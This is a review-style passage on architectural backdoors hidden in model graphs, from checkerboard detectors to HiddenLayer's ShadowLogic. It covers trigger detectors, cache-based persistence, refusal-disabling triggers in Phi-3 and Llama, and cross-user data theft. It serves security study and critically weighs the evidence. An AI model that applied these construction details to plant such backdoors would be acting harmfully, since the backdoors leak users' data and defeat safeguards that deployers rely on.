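The tenth power makes the detector very sensitive to contrast. Halving the contrast of the checkerboard reduces the output by a factor of almost 300 million. The detector is less sensitive to shape, because an average doesn't depend on the order of the pixels. A sharp edge with five white pixels on one side and four black ones on the other also produces an output of 12,400. Few photographs contain pure black and pure white within three pixels of each other, but a scan of printed text could easily set it off.

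The output of 2.3 for a white patch is a small false signal. Langford and colleagues explain that a network trained with the detector in place learns to compensate for the detector's average leakage. The same detector reduces accuracy if an attacker adds it after training.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and after retraining

Bober-Irizar and colleagues ran their main comparison on the VGG-11 network and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They compared their backdoor with the poisoning used in BadNets and with handcrafted weights. The trigger was a checkerboard in the bottom left corner of the image. Triggered accuracy is the share of images with the trigger that the model still classifies correctly, so the attacker wants it to be low.

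| Attack | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural backdoor | 80.2% | 10.0% |

They trained 50 models for each row of the table and kept the one with the highest ratio of clean to triggered accuracy among those with at least 75 per cent clean accuracy. A dishonest publisher could make the same selection before uploading a model, so the table fairly represents what a victim might download, but not a typical training run.

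In the main version of the attack, the attacker cannot choose which class the model predicts for triggered images. The backdoor adds such a huge number to the features that the differences between images become negligible, so the later layers give every triggered image the same answer. That answer depends on the weights that honest training happened to produce. CIFAR-10's test images are divided equally among ten classes, so a model that always gives the same answer is right exactly 10 per cent of the time.

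The architectural backdoor did no better than BadNets in this test, and it reduced clean accuracy slightly more. It had an advantage when the victim changed the weights. In the fine-tuning experiment on German and Belgian road signs, it kept working while both weight backdoors faded. The model's accuracy on triggered images occasionally jumped when fine-tuning changed the class it assigned to all of them.

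In the test of retraining from scratch, the victim trained the network to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. The attacker could no longer select the best run, so the researchers reported the spread over 50 runs. Retraining removed the weight backdoors, but a checkerboard still reduced the accuracy of the network with the architectural backdoor to chance, about an eighth of its clean accuracy. With the checkerboard present, that network misidentified the people in four sample photographs as Will Smith with 100 per cent confidence. It was also somewhat less accurate on clean faces than the other networks, but a victim could notice this only by training an unaltered network for comparison.

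### Three conditions for a backdoor that survives retraining

Bober-Irizar and colleagues derived three conditions from these experiments. One is that a direct path must run from the input through the detector to the output, because any learned layer on the way could scramble the signal or learn to cancel it. They relaxed this condition in their own design, where the signal still passes through the fully connected layers. This works as long as the detector rarely fires during training, because nothing in training then pushes those layers to counteract it.

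The detector must also work without learned weights, or retraining will erase it along with everything else.

The third condition applies only if the attacker wants to choose the wrong answer. A standard output layer treats all classes alike before training, so the attacker can't know which class a disturbance in the features will favour. Choosing one requires an asymmetric component, such as a connection from the detector to a single class. In the toy classifier's graph backdoor, the detector fed only the dog logit. In the published version of their paper, Bober-Irizar and colleagues report testing such a connection on CIFAR-10. After they retrained the model from scratch, it assigned every triggered image to the chosen class, whichever class they picked. They used the untargeted version for their main experiments because an unusual output layer is much easier to spot.

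They also searched for backdoored architectures automatically. They modified DARTS, a program that searches for accurate architectures, to favour those that did worse on triggered images of handwritten digits. The architectures it found responded differently to triggered images, but the difference was too small to change many answers, and a few epochs of fine-tuning removed it. The only backdoors from the search that survived used impossible inputs, such as negative pixels in images whose pixels are always positive. Clean training data doesn't contain those inputs, so training on it doesn't correct the model's response to them.

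### Architectures that are easier to fool

Pang, Li and colleagues (2022) had more success with a different kind of search, though what they found is harder to classify. In *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, they looked for ordinary-looking architectures that remain unusually easy to attack after clean training, rather than adding a detector. A second network, the trigger generator, produces a different trigger for each image.

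Training a model and a generator for every candidate would have taken too long, so the researchers estimated how quickly a generator would learn to fool each candidate while its weights were still random. In a test on 900 random architectures, this estimate predicted the attack success rate well but hardly predicted clean accuracy at all. The search then started from random architectures and repeatedly replaced single operations in the promising ones.

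They trained the architecture it found on clean CIFAR-10 images, then trained a generator to attack the result. The attack succeeded on 81.5 per cent of images, compared with 59.7 per cent for ResNet18, a common human-designed architecture, and about 50 per cent for two random architectures. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the advantage was smaller, with success rates of 61.0 and 53.5 per cent. The architecture's accuracy on clean images was lower than ResNet18's on both datasets.

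Nobody had tampered with ResNet18, yet the attack worked on it 59.7 per cent of the time, which makes it resemble an adversarial example more than a backdoor. The search raised the success rate by about 22 percentage points. Pang and colleagues suggest that the architecture it found contains "shortcuts" that recognise trigger patterns. This architecture has no separate branch for an inspector to find, which makes it stealthier than the checkerboard detector but also much less reliable.

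### Detectors built from logic gates

The checkerboard detector took careful manual design and worked for one kind of pattern. Langford and colleagues replaced it with a general method, based on the fact that a network can compute the simple logical operations on which digital circuits depend. One such operation, NAND, takes two values that are each 0 or 1 and gives 0 only if both are 1. With ordinary arithmetic it is

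$$\text{NAND}(a,b) = \text{sign}\big((1-a)+(1-b)\big)$$

where sign gives 1 for a positive number and 0 for zero. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the sum is 0 and so is the result. Otherwise the sum is positive and the result is 1. Any logical rule, however complicated, can be written as a combination of NAND operations, so an attacker can build a detector for any exact pattern of black and white pixels.

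If the trigger for the three-pixel toy classifier is bright, dark, bright, the detector must compute "$x_1$ and not $x_2$ and $x_3$", where "not $x_2$" is $1-x_2$ and "and" is one minus NAND. For the image (1, 0, 1), "not $x_2$" is 1, so both "and" operations give 1. For (1, 1, 1), "not $x_2$" is 0, so the result is 0. A near miss such as (1, 0.1, 1) also gives 0, because the sum inside the sign function is slightly positive. This prevents false alarms, but even slight dimming would stop the detector from firing.

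None of these operations has learned parameters. They are also hard to ban one by one because there are many ways to build NAND. Langford and colleagues randomly searched combinations of four basic operations and found 1,067 that compute NAND exactly and 7,709 that come close.

To suppress the faint detections that can disturb ordinary images, the researchers add a sharpening step. If the detector $d(x)$ gives the value $v$ when the trigger is present, they compute

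$$d^*(x) = \big(1-\text{ReLU}(d(x)-v)\big)^{\alpha} \times \big(1-\text{ReLU}(v-d(x))\big)^{\alpha}$$

ReLU is a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. When $d(x)$ equals $v$, both factors are 1. When $d(x)$ differs from $v$ by 0.1, one factor is still 1 and the other is $0.9^{\alpha}$, which is about 0.005 for $\alpha = 50$. The product therefore acts almost like a yes-or-no test of whether $d(x)$ equals $v$, provided that $d(x)$ stays within 1 of $v$.

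The sharpened detector then controls the output of the original model $f$:

$$f^*(x) = f(x)\,\big(1-d^*(x)\big)$$

With the trigger present, $d^*(x)$ is 1 and every class scores zero, whatever the weights are. Training cannot repair this. A training step changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, and for a triggered input that effect is

$$\frac{\partial f^*}{\partial \theta} = \big(1-d^*(x)\big)\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} = 0$$

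Even if a victim found triggered images and trained the model on them with the correct labels, the model would learn nothing about them. This was not guaranteed for the network built by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, because its later layers could in principle learn to compensate.

The guarantee covers any change to the weights of the published graph, but not changes to the graph itself. If a developer puts a new learned layer in front of the model, that layer may distort the trigger before it reaches the detector.

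### Twelve types and what they cost

Langford and colleagues classify architectural backdoors by how they detect the trigger, how the resulting signal travels through the network, and what effect it has where it arrives.

These backdoors fall into twelve types, depending on the kind of detector, the path its signal takes and the attacker's goal. The detector can contain fixed constants, such as a stored copy of the pattern it detects, or consist entirely of operations. Its signal can travel along a separate path, as in the checkerboard design, or along a shared path, through the same layers as the ordinary data. On an interleaved path, the signal joins the ordinary data in some layers and bypasses others, and several partial detectors have to work together. The backdoor can be targeted, producing an answer that the attacker chose, or untargeted, spoiling the answer.

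The researchers built all twelve types and trained them on CIFAR-10. Every type worked on every triggered image and did not reduce accuracy on clean images. When they trained a network with and without the backdoor from the same random starting point, the final weights were bit-for-bit identical. The types differed mainly in running time and in how many lines of code they added to the model definition.

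| Detector and path | Targeted: extra time, extra lines | Untargeted: extra time, extra lines |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, shared | 11,380%, over 100 | 3.5%, 6 |
| Operations, separate | 6.0%, 7 | 5.4%, 6 |
| Operations, interleaved | 7.7%, 20 | 8.0%, 22 |
| Constants, shared | 4.5%, over 100 | 4.4%, 8 |
| Constants, separate | 4.6%, 8 | 4.3%, 9 |
| Constants, interleaved | 6.2%, 16 | 6.4%, 15 |

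A targeted attack along a shared path is difficult because the attacker has to turn the input into something the learned layers will assign to the chosen class, without knowing those layers. Building such an attack from operations alone made the network more than a hundred times slower, which any user would notice. The other eleven types slowed it by 8 per cent or less.

The perfect scores need careful interpretation because Langford and colleagues used the checkerboard trigger in all these experiments, to allow comparison with the earlier work. The case for arbitrary triggers therefore rests on the logical construction, which is sound, rather than on tests with many patterns. Childress and colleagues point out that no mainstream benchmark supplies models with the malicious parts of the graph marked in detail. Each team so far has mostly tested backdoors of its own design.

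An attacker can also add an exact detector to a trained model, since it changes nothing until the trigger appears. Langford and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet18 to 92.96 per cent accuracy and loaded its weights into architectures with backdoors. In eight of nine tests with deliberately imperfect detectors, accuracy stayed the same or almost the same. It fell to 90.76 per cent in the remaining test, where the detector had an average error of 0.1 and fed its signal into the shared path.

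They also let the detector read data other than the raw input, including the model's own output, as long as the attacker can interpret that data without knowing the weights. One of their examples responds to the scores for three classes by raising the score of a fourth. A defender who follows only the connections from the input would miss it.

### Backdoors that move data between users

The attacks described so far only make a model give wrong answers. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) used the graph to steal and replace other users' answers.

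The attack exploits batching. To use its hardware efficiently, a server collects requests from several users and runs them through the model together. Each request occupies one row of a large array, and the server returns each row's result to the user who sent the request. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, no operation mixes one row with another, so changing the weights alone cannot send one user's data to someone else. An attacker who can add operations can copy data from one row to another. Some unaltered models that divide their work among specialised sub-networks already leak a little information between rows, because requests compete for the same sub-networks.

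The detector sits in the first layer and reads the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results that a language model reuses while generating text. It adds up the stored numbers for the start of the attacker's prompt and compares the sum with a constant the attacker computed in advance. The start of the prompt stays in the cache, so the backdoor remains active for the whole answer.

Let $t$ be 1 if the sum matches and 0 if it does not, and let $z_A$ and $z_V$ be the model's outputs for the attacker and the victim. In what Küchler and colleagues call the get attack, the attacker receives the victim's output:

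$$z_A' = (1-t)\,z_A + t\,z_V$$

In the set attack, the victim receives the attacker's output:

$$z_V' = (1-t)\,z_V + t\,z_A$$

Both effects are deterministic. Once the detector fires, the copying always works, so the researchers call it 100 per cent effective by definition and ran no trials of it. In the language model Gemma-2B, the two attacks together added 19 operations to a graph of more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a file of 5.7 gigabytes.

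Only the copying is certain. The attacker and victim must be in the same batch, and the published example assumes that the attacker occupies the first row and the victim the second. If a server assigned eight requests to rows at random, the attacker would land in the first row one time in eight, but could try repeatedly. The attacker also doesn't control who else is in the batch. As Küchler and colleagues acknowledge, this makes it hard to target a particular person, though eavesdropping on whoever is there is much easier.

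Neither attack reveals the victim's question, because the detector acts after the model has processed the question. To reveal it, the researchers used a third method, called steering, which changes the model's internal activity so that the victim's output begins by repeating the question. Steering can also make the model refuse a request or threaten the user.

To find the right change, they fine-tuned a small part of the model for ten epochs on 100 texts paired with the desired kind of answer. They kept the difference between the old and new weights and applied it only when the trigger was present. Steering is probabilistic because the model still generates the answer word by word. The table gives the success rate on 100 texts at the best layer for each purpose, with the rate for the unaltered model in brackets.

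| Effect on the answer | Gemma-2B-IT | Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct | Apertus-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the user's question | 93% (8%) | 100% (6%) | 99% (5%) |
| Refuses the request | 100% (0%) | 100% (29%) | 100% (11%) |
| Threatens to report the user | 99% (2%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

At the worst layers, the rates for Gemma were only 7, 9 and 3 per cent. This is a small obstacle for an attacker, who can try every layer before publishing the model. The test for refusals was lenient, as it counted any answer containing "sorry". It counted 29 per cent of the unaltered Qwen model's answers as refusals.

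Küchler and colleagues think the main danger comes from third parties who convert a model to another format or upload a fine-tuned copy. A dishonest host would need such a backdoor mainly in a service that uses protected hardware or cryptography to hide data even from the host. A backdoor in the graph might get around that protection.

These backdoors may be less durable than the ones in image models. The constant in the detector comes from running the trigger through one set of weights. If a developer fine-tuned the weights that produce the cached numbers, the sum could shift and the detector could stop firing. Retraining from scratch would almost certainly break it. The researchers note that other detectors are possible, and one that read the incoming token IDs directly would avoid this problem.

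### A stored vector in vision-language models

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, July 2026) describes a detector of that sort. Their backdoor targets vision-language models, which take both images and text, and changes how a model responds to the attacker's trigger instead of crossing between users.

A model of this kind processes its input in a series of layers. After layer $i$ it holds an internal representation $\phi_i(x)$, a long list of numbers for each token. The backdoor adds a stored vector $s$ to this representation when the detector $T(x)$ finds the trigger:

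$$\tilde{\phi}_i(x) = \phi_i(x) + s\,T(x)$$

The detector compares the number of each token $z$ in the text with the number of the trigger token $\tau$:

$$T(x) = \max_z\, \sigma\big(100\,(0.5 - |z-\tau|)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns large positive numbers into almost 1 and large negative numbers into almost 0. Token numbers are whole numbers, so a match gives $\sigma(50) \approx 1$ and anything else gives at most $\sigma(-50) \approx 0$. If any token matches, the maximum is about 1 and the model adds the vector.

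To compute the vector, the attacker runs two small sets of examples through the model. Set $\mathcal{A}$ shows the behaviour the attacker wants and set $\mathcal{B}$ does not. The vector is the difference between their average representations, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$:

$$s = \lambda\,(\mu_{\mathcal{A}} - \mu_{\mathcal{B}})$$

If each representation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) for refused requests and (1, 2) for ordinary ones, the difference would be (3, −1). At a strength of 2, the backdoor would add (6, −2) to every triggered representation, pushing it towards those that lead to a refusal. Briglia and colleagues needed only 32 pairs of prompts to compute a refusal vector.

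They first used this vector to make models refuse harmless questions about pictures. With the trigger present, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 100 per cent of the questions in both test collections, and LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 98.7 and 99.8 per cent. In another test, the models had to name the make of a car, and the attacker wanted them to answer "BMW" for cars of other makes. LLaVA did so 99.8 per cent of the time and Qwen 99.1 per cent. Accuracy without the trigger did not change in either test.

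Image search was harder to manipulate without making the results less accurate. The researchers used BLIP, a model that ranks pictures by how well they match a description, and tried to replace men with women in the top result. The share of top results showing women rose from 15.2 to 65.1 per cent, but the share of searches that put the correct picture first fell from 34.8 to 11.7 per cent. Shifting results from women to men reduced accuracy by a similar amount. Stronger steering in later layers brought the share close to 100 per cent, but the results then had little to do with the search.

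The attacker has to choose the strength carefully. In the car test, the attack on LLaVA succeeded 59.9 per cent of the time at a strength of 1, 99.8 per cent at 2 and never at 4, where the model no longer produced usable answers. Qwen hardly responded at a strength of 1 and needed 3. The vector for refusals also had to come from examples that included a picture, even a plain black one. At the strength that worked best for LLaVA, a vector computed from text alone caused refusals on 64.8 per cent of the questions in one collection, compared with 98.7 per cent for the vector computed from examples with pictures.

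The triggers in these tests were not very stealthy. Briglia and colleagues used the word "image" for refusals and "car" for the brand test, inserting "image" into every triggered question. People who ask a model about pictures often use "image", so a developer would probably see the refusals within minutes. A rare token would avoid this, and the detector would match it just as reliably. Other experiments used a Cyrillic letter that looks identical to the Latin "o" as the trigger.

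Ordinary fine-tuning changes neither the detector nor the stored vector. The vector's effect still depends on the weights, though, because it is a direction in the representation that one trained model learned. If the model were retrained from scratch, the detector would still recognise the trigger and add the same vector, but in the new representation that vector would probably no longer mean "refuse" or "BMW".

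## HiddenLayer's graph backdoors in image models

Bober-Irizar and colleagues studied an attacker who alters a network's definition before the victim trains it. In HiddenLayer's method, published in October 2024 as ShadowLogic, the attacker instead adds operations to the saved graph of a trained model, without any further training.

HiddenLayer, whose investors include the venture funds of Microsoft, IBM and Capital One, sells AI security products, including a scanner that looks for such additions. It therefore has a commercial interest in presenting graph backdoors as new and dangerous. But Wickens and colleagues published enough of the added logic for readers to check parts of it by hand.

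### Adding logic to a saved graph

Wickens and colleagues worked with models in the ONNX format. They built a small detector graph that outputs 1 if it finds the trigger and 0 otherwise. They then joined it to the target model's graph so that both receive the same input and the detector's output determines whether the model's own answer is used. The researchers say the method works for any format that saves a graph, such as Google's TensorFlow or Apple's CoreML.

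The trigger can be anything the graph's operations can compute. Besides patterns of pixels, the researchers suggest a checksum (a number calculated from the input data) or a second neural network embedded in the first.

### How much of the method was new

In a press release, HiddenLayer (2024) called ShadowLogic a "groundbreaking discovery". Its technical post compares ShadowLogic with only two earlier papers, BadNets and a paper by Goldwasser and colleagues on undetectable backdoors, and describes both as attacks that need poisoned data or special training. That description omits part of the second paper. Bober-Irizar and colleagues had noted in 2022 that Goldwasser and colleagues also found a way to add an extra component to a network's definition.

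The post does not mention its closest precedent. Three years earlier, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, had added backdoors to finished models without retraining them. They converted a compiled model back into a graph, inserted a trigger detector and a conditional module, and recompiled the result. The conditional module uses ordinary arithmetic to choose between the model's answer $f(x)$ and the attacker's answer $o$:

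$$y = m\,o + (1-m)\,f(x)$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the detector finds the trigger and 0 if it does not. Li and colleagues added this module to five image classifiers, including a version of ResNet. When the trigger was a warning icon on a phone screen, the detector found it in 89.3 per cent of the volunteers' photographs that included it. They also put altered models into copies of 116 Android apps, and 54 of the apps still ran normally.

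Other researchers had published related ideas. *PoTrojan* (2018) describes adding neurons with hand-set weights to a network. In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues inserted a backdoor during compilation.

ShadowLogic differs from DeepPayload in its detectors. Li and colleagues trained a separate network of 30,625 weights to recognise the icon, and its false alarms lowered the accuracy of the five classifiers by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. HiddenLayer's detectors apply fixed rules, which need no training and can be exact. The company also applied the approach to object detection and, with the small language model Phi-3, to text. These are useful additions to a known method, but they do not make ShadowLogic a discovery.

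### The red-pixel trigger in ResNet

Wickens and colleagues first attacked a ResNet model that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. Their trigger was the color pure red, which they added to a photograph as a small square in the top left corner.

Before a photograph reaches the graph, other software resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels and rescales its colours. In each colour channel, a brightness $v$ between 0 and 255 becomes

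$$x = \frac{v/255 - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel in ImageNet. The detector receives only the rescaled values, so the researchers had to define "pure red" in those terms.

| Channel | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | Condition in the graph | Brightness that meets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.485 | 0.229 | above 2.15 | 250 to 255 |
| Green | 0.456 | 0.224 | below −2.0 | 0 to 2 |
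| Blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | below −1.79 | 0 |

For example, a red brightness of 250 becomes 2.163 and passes, while 249 becomes 2.146 and fails. The detector outputs 1 if any pixel in the image meets all three conditions.

Wickens and colleagues write in the post that they next multiplied the detector's output by a constant and added the product to the model's output, to weight it heavily towards the class they wanted. They give the constant as 0, which would add nothing. They may have confused the constant with the class number, because the wrong answer they chose, "tench" (a freshwater fish), is class 0 in ImageNet. If so, the backdoor works like the one in the toy classifier's graph, with a constant large enough to raise the tench logit above the other 999.

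The researchers tested 11 photographs, of subjects ranging from a German shepherd to a geyser, with and without the red square. The altered model labelled all 11 "tench" when the square was present and gave them their usual labels when it was absent. The unaltered ResNet gave the photographs their usual labels even with the square.

Eleven successes are good evidence that the attack works, since a fixed rule that responds to one pure red square will respond to the next, but much weaker evidence that the backdoor stays inactive on ordinary images. The published rule accepts a red pixel anywhere in the image, so one naturally red pixel could trigger the backdoor. Only 18 of the 16.8 million possible colours qualify, but a resized image has 50,176 pixels, so if every pixel had a random colour, about 5 per cent of images would contain a match.

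Real photographs are not random, and pure red is probably rare in most of them, though it is common in logos and diagrams. If the false alarm rate were 5 per cent, a set of 11 clean photographs would still produce no false alarms 57 per cent of the time. This is a weakness of the demonstration more than of the method, because an attacker could choose a more specific pattern.

### Triggers in the model's own output

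Wickens and colleagues also built a ResNet backdoor that is triggered by the model's own prediction, so the image needs no added mark. When the original network classifies an image as "German shepherd", the added operations change the label to "Pomeranian". In a test on four photographs, the backdoored model labelled the German shepherd as a Pomeranian, while the labels of a real Pomeranian, a Yorkshire terrier and a coral fungus stayed the same.

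This backdoor would barely affect an overall accuracy score. If a test set contains equal numbers of all 1,000 classes, getting every German shepherd wrong lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. But a developer who checked accuracy class by class would find the backdoor immediately, because the model could never output "German shepherd".

The third image demonstration used YOLO, a system that finds objects in video and draws a box around each one. The trigger was a person and a cup in the same scene, and the backdoor responded by removing the person from the results. YOLO has separate outputs for small, medium and large objects, so the person and the cup may appear in different ones. The researchers therefore merged the class results from all three outputs and checked whether both classes were present. If they were, an added conditional step returned the results without the person.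 Otherwise, it returned the original results.

Li and colleagues had already described a trespasser who walks past a smart camera undetected by holding a trigger object. Their attack needed a trained detector to find the object, whereas HiddenLayer's backdoor uses YOLO's existing ability to recognise cups. This makes the backdoor simpler to build, but it fails if YOLO misses the cup. It also relies on the positions of "person" and "cup" in the list of classes, so a developer who fine-tuned the model for a different list might accidentally disable the backdoor or make it respond to two other objects.

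Wickens and colleagues state that the altered YOLO works in real time with no loss of performance. They support this with a visual comparison of the two models but give no figures for accuracy, speed or false alarms.

### The persistence test of August 2025

HiddenLayer also stated in the 2024 post, without reporting a test, that ShadowLogic backdoors persist through fine-tuning. Childress and colleagues later wrote in their survey that the behaviour persisted "even after full ImageNet retraining", but the post describes no such experiment.

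The following August, HiddenLayer published a fine-tuning test in *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025). The researchers trained a small network to decide whether an image contains a person. It had three convolutional layers and about 2.2 million weights, less than a tenth as many as the ResNet50 classifier. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to add a backdoor to the Python code that defines the network. The new code checks whether the four pixels in the top left corner are pure red. If so, it replaces the model's two logits with 100 for "not person" and −100 for "person".

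In the original ShadowLogic method, the attacker edits a saved graph. Ring and Divyanshu instead put the backdoor into the source code and then exported the graph, which is closer to what Bober-Irizar and colleagues did. The exported graph has the same kind of added branch, so the test is still relevant to the claim about fine-tuning.

For comparison, the researchers made a weight backdoor by fine-tuning the original model on poisoned data. They added the red square to 30 per cent of the "person" images and relabelled them "not person". They then fine-tuned both backdoored models on clean data.

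| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| ShadowLogic | 76.77% | 100% |
| ShadowLogic after clean fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning, then clean fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

The original model, which has no backdoor, gave the attacker's answer on 36.16 per cent of the images with the square, presumably because it misses many people anyway. This is the base rate for the other figures. The last figure in the table, 35.68 per cent, is slightly below it, so clean fine-tuning left no measurable trace of the poisoned backdoor. Ring and Divyanshu write that the backdoor "more than halved in efficacy", which understates the result. They also predict that longer fine-tuning would weaken it further, although by this measure it already had no effect.

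The poisoned backdoor was a weak baseline from the start. It raised the attack success rate by only 38 of a possible 64 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by more than nine points, which a developer would probably notice. The original BadNets attack on handwritten digits did far better on both measures.

An attacker who expected the victim to fine-tune the model would also choose a more durable weight backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) cites several methods for making backdoors survive fine-tuning, including one that aligns the clean and malicious gradients. The paper's own attack trains a backdoor into an image model and suppresses it before release, so that the victim's fine-tuning activates it. Ring and Divyanshu's comparison therefore shows that their graph backdoor outlasted one poorly made weight backdoor after what they call "a short training run", but not how graph backdoors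 compare with the best weight backdoors.

### Why fine-tuning and conversion leave the backdoor in place

The short training run matters less for the graph backdoor because, as in Langford and colleagues' designs, neither the detector nor the answer it imposes depends on weights that fine-tuning could change. The 100 per cent success rate therefore follows from the code, and the experiment mainly confirms that the code works as written. For the same reason, a larger network should give the same result.

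The road-sign experiment by Bober-Irizar and colleagues independently supports this principle, but nobody appears to have published an independent replication of HiddenLayer's tests. SecurityWeek's *ShadowLogic Attack Targets AI Model Graphs to Create Codeless Backdoors*, a trade-press report, repeated the company's claims without testing them.

Ring and Divyanshu also converted the altered model from PyTorch, the framework they had trained it in, to ONNX and then to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for running models quickly on its chips. The backdoor worked in both formats. An exporter copies the model's operations into the new file, including the detector's comparisons. TensorRT then merges and rearranges operations for speed. It can safely discard an operation only if the output does not depend on it, and this model's output depends on the detector.

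*(A)iSpy* (2026) reports a similar result for a different attack, in which a malicious operator in an ONNX graph leaks the model's internal activity. Optimisation simplified the legitimate part of the graph but preserved the malicious branch.

Changes to an image before it reaches the graph can still stop the backdoor. Ring and Divyanshu's detector requires a red value of almost exactly 1 and green and blue values of almost exactly 0. If a camera records a red brightness of 254 instead of 255, the value is 0.996 and the detector misses the trigger. An intruder with a red sticker would therefore almost never fool the security camera in the researchers' example. The trigger suits an attacker who can edit the image file. ResNet's colour rescaling would disable the detector completely, because it would change pure red's value in the red channel from 1 to 2.25.

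A developer can also remove the backdoor without knowing that it exists. The model's weights are harmless, and copying them into a clean definition of the same network does not carry over the added branch. Replacing the end of a saved graph to suit new classes could cut the connection through which the detector overrides the model's answer. Ring and Divyanshu kept the altered definition and the same two classes throughout, so their test covers only fine-tuning of the model as received.

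## HiddenLayer's graph backdoors in language models and agents

An image classifier runs its graph once per answer, but a language model runs its graph once for every token it writes, so a backdoor that produces a whole sentence has to stay active over many runs. HiddenLayer has published three graph backdoors that do this, all of which record their state in the key-value cache. The first makes a model write a fixed sentence, the second switches off refusals, and the third changes an AI agent's web requests.

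### Why the backdoor needs a memory

In the first run, the model receives the whole prompt and computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Software outside the graph picks one token, usually a likely one, and uses it as the input to the next run. The software also passes back the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results, so that the model doesn't have to process the prompt again.

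This is a problem for an attacker, because the operations in a graph keep no state from one run to the next. A detector that looks for a trigger in the input will find it in the first run, when the input includes the prompt. In each later run, the only input is the token the model has just written, so the detector finds nothing, and the backdoor could replace only one token of the answer.

Only the text and the cache carry over from one run to the next, so HiddenLayer's researchers used the cache as the backdoor's memory. HiddenLayer's backdoors write their own numbers into the cache, whereas Küchler and colleagues' detector only reads it.

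### The Phi-3 demonstration

In October 2024, Wickens and colleagues altered Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from Microsoft. When the prompt contained the word "ShadowLogic", the model returned "Model has been jailbroken, will now follow all instructions". One part of the added logic checks the input, another keeps the state and a third replaces the output.

The input checker compares every token $x_i$ in the prompt with every token $t_j$ in the trigger. It then computes

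$$c = \min_j \max_i\, [x_i = t_j]$$

where the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The maximum shows whether a given piece of the trigger appears anywhere in the prompt, and the minimum is 1 only if every piece appears.

If $c$ is 1, the second part overwrites a few numbers in the cache with a marker. In each later run, it checks for the marker and writes it again for the next run. The backdoor uses a counter in the marker to select the next token of the attacker's sentence.

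The output editor receives the model's own logits and a second set that favours the attacker's next token. It passes on the second set if either the input checker or the marker shows that the backdoor is active. With one token per word, the first three runs after a triggered prompt go like this:

| Run | New input | Trigger in the input? | Marker in the cache? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole prompt | Yes | No | "Model" |
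| 2 | "Model" | No | Yes, next word is the second | "has" |
| 3 | "has" | No | Yes, next word is the third | "been" |

The sentence about a jailbreak is only text. The demonstration shows control over what the model writes, but the added logic does not affect refusals.

The input checker also ignores the order of the trigger's tokens and the distance between them, so it can fire on text that doesn't contain the trigger word. If a tokenizer split the trigger into "Shadow" and "Logic", a long report with those two words on different pages would set off the backdoor. If each token appeared by chance in 5 per cent of long prompts, independently of the other, the backdoor would fire by mistake on one in 400. An attacker could prevent this by checking the order too. Wickens and colleagues support the demonstration with a video but give no success or false-alarm rate.

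### A trigger that switches off refusals

A year later, HiddenLayer researchers published a conference paper, *ShadowLogic: Backdoors in Any Whitebox LLM* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025), on a backdoor that does affect refusals. They altered the graphs of Phi-3 and of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. When a secret phrase appears in the prompt, the added operations change the model's internal activity so that it is much less likely to refuse. A marker in the cache keeps the change active for the rest of the answer.

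The researchers tested both models on prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The unaltered models complied with none of them. With the backdoor active, Phi-3 complied with 62 per cent and Llama with 70 per cent. The backdoor's operations added 1.2 per cent to the response time, or about 5 milliseconds on a baseline of 400, which a user would not notice.

The first Phi-3 backdoor replaces the output, so it should work whenever its detector fires. Here the model still writes the answer, and the backdoor only makes some answers more likely, which probably explains why about a third of the harmful requests failed. The paper does not give the number of prompts or explain how the researchers judged success. A model that stops refusing may still give a useless or false answer, which a lenient test would count as a success.

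The evidence that the altered models behave normally without the trigger is also incomplete. Schulz and colleagues describe ordinary answers as "visually indistinguishable" from those of the unaltered models, but they report no benchmark scores and no false-alarm rate. False alarms may be common, because the trigger check, as the paper summarises it, accepts any single piece of the phrase. If that summary is accurate, a trigger phrase containing a common word fragment would switch off refusals for many users who had never heard of the phrase.

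The paper includes no test of whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning. It describes survival as plausible, citing Ring and Divyanshu's test on a small image network. The backdoor in that test replaced the network's answer outright, but this one affects refusals through layers that fine-tuning changes, so further training might weaken its effect.

The attack is useful only against a model that somebody else runs. Anyone who has an open model's file can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it, without needing a secret phrase. But if a company runs a public chatbot on the altered file, the attacker has a jailbreak for that chatbot that nobody else knows. Schulz and colleagues point out that a developer could also use the technique defensively, for example to make a model refuse more harmful requests.

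An experiment by Briglia and colleagues comes closest to independent support for a triggered safety failure. They showed two vision-language models about 20,000 harmful images and asked whether each was harmful. With the trigger in the question, both models answered "No" every time, while their accuracy without it stayed the same. They wrote their backdoor into the models' source code instead of an exported ONNX graph. Their task was also easier, since a wrong "No" is a single word and complying with a harmful request takes a full answer.

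### How Agentic ShadowLogic reroutes a request

The third backdoor changes what an agent does. An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as the address of a web page to fetch. The software around the model reads the call and carries it out. Users normally see only the reply the model writes afterwards.

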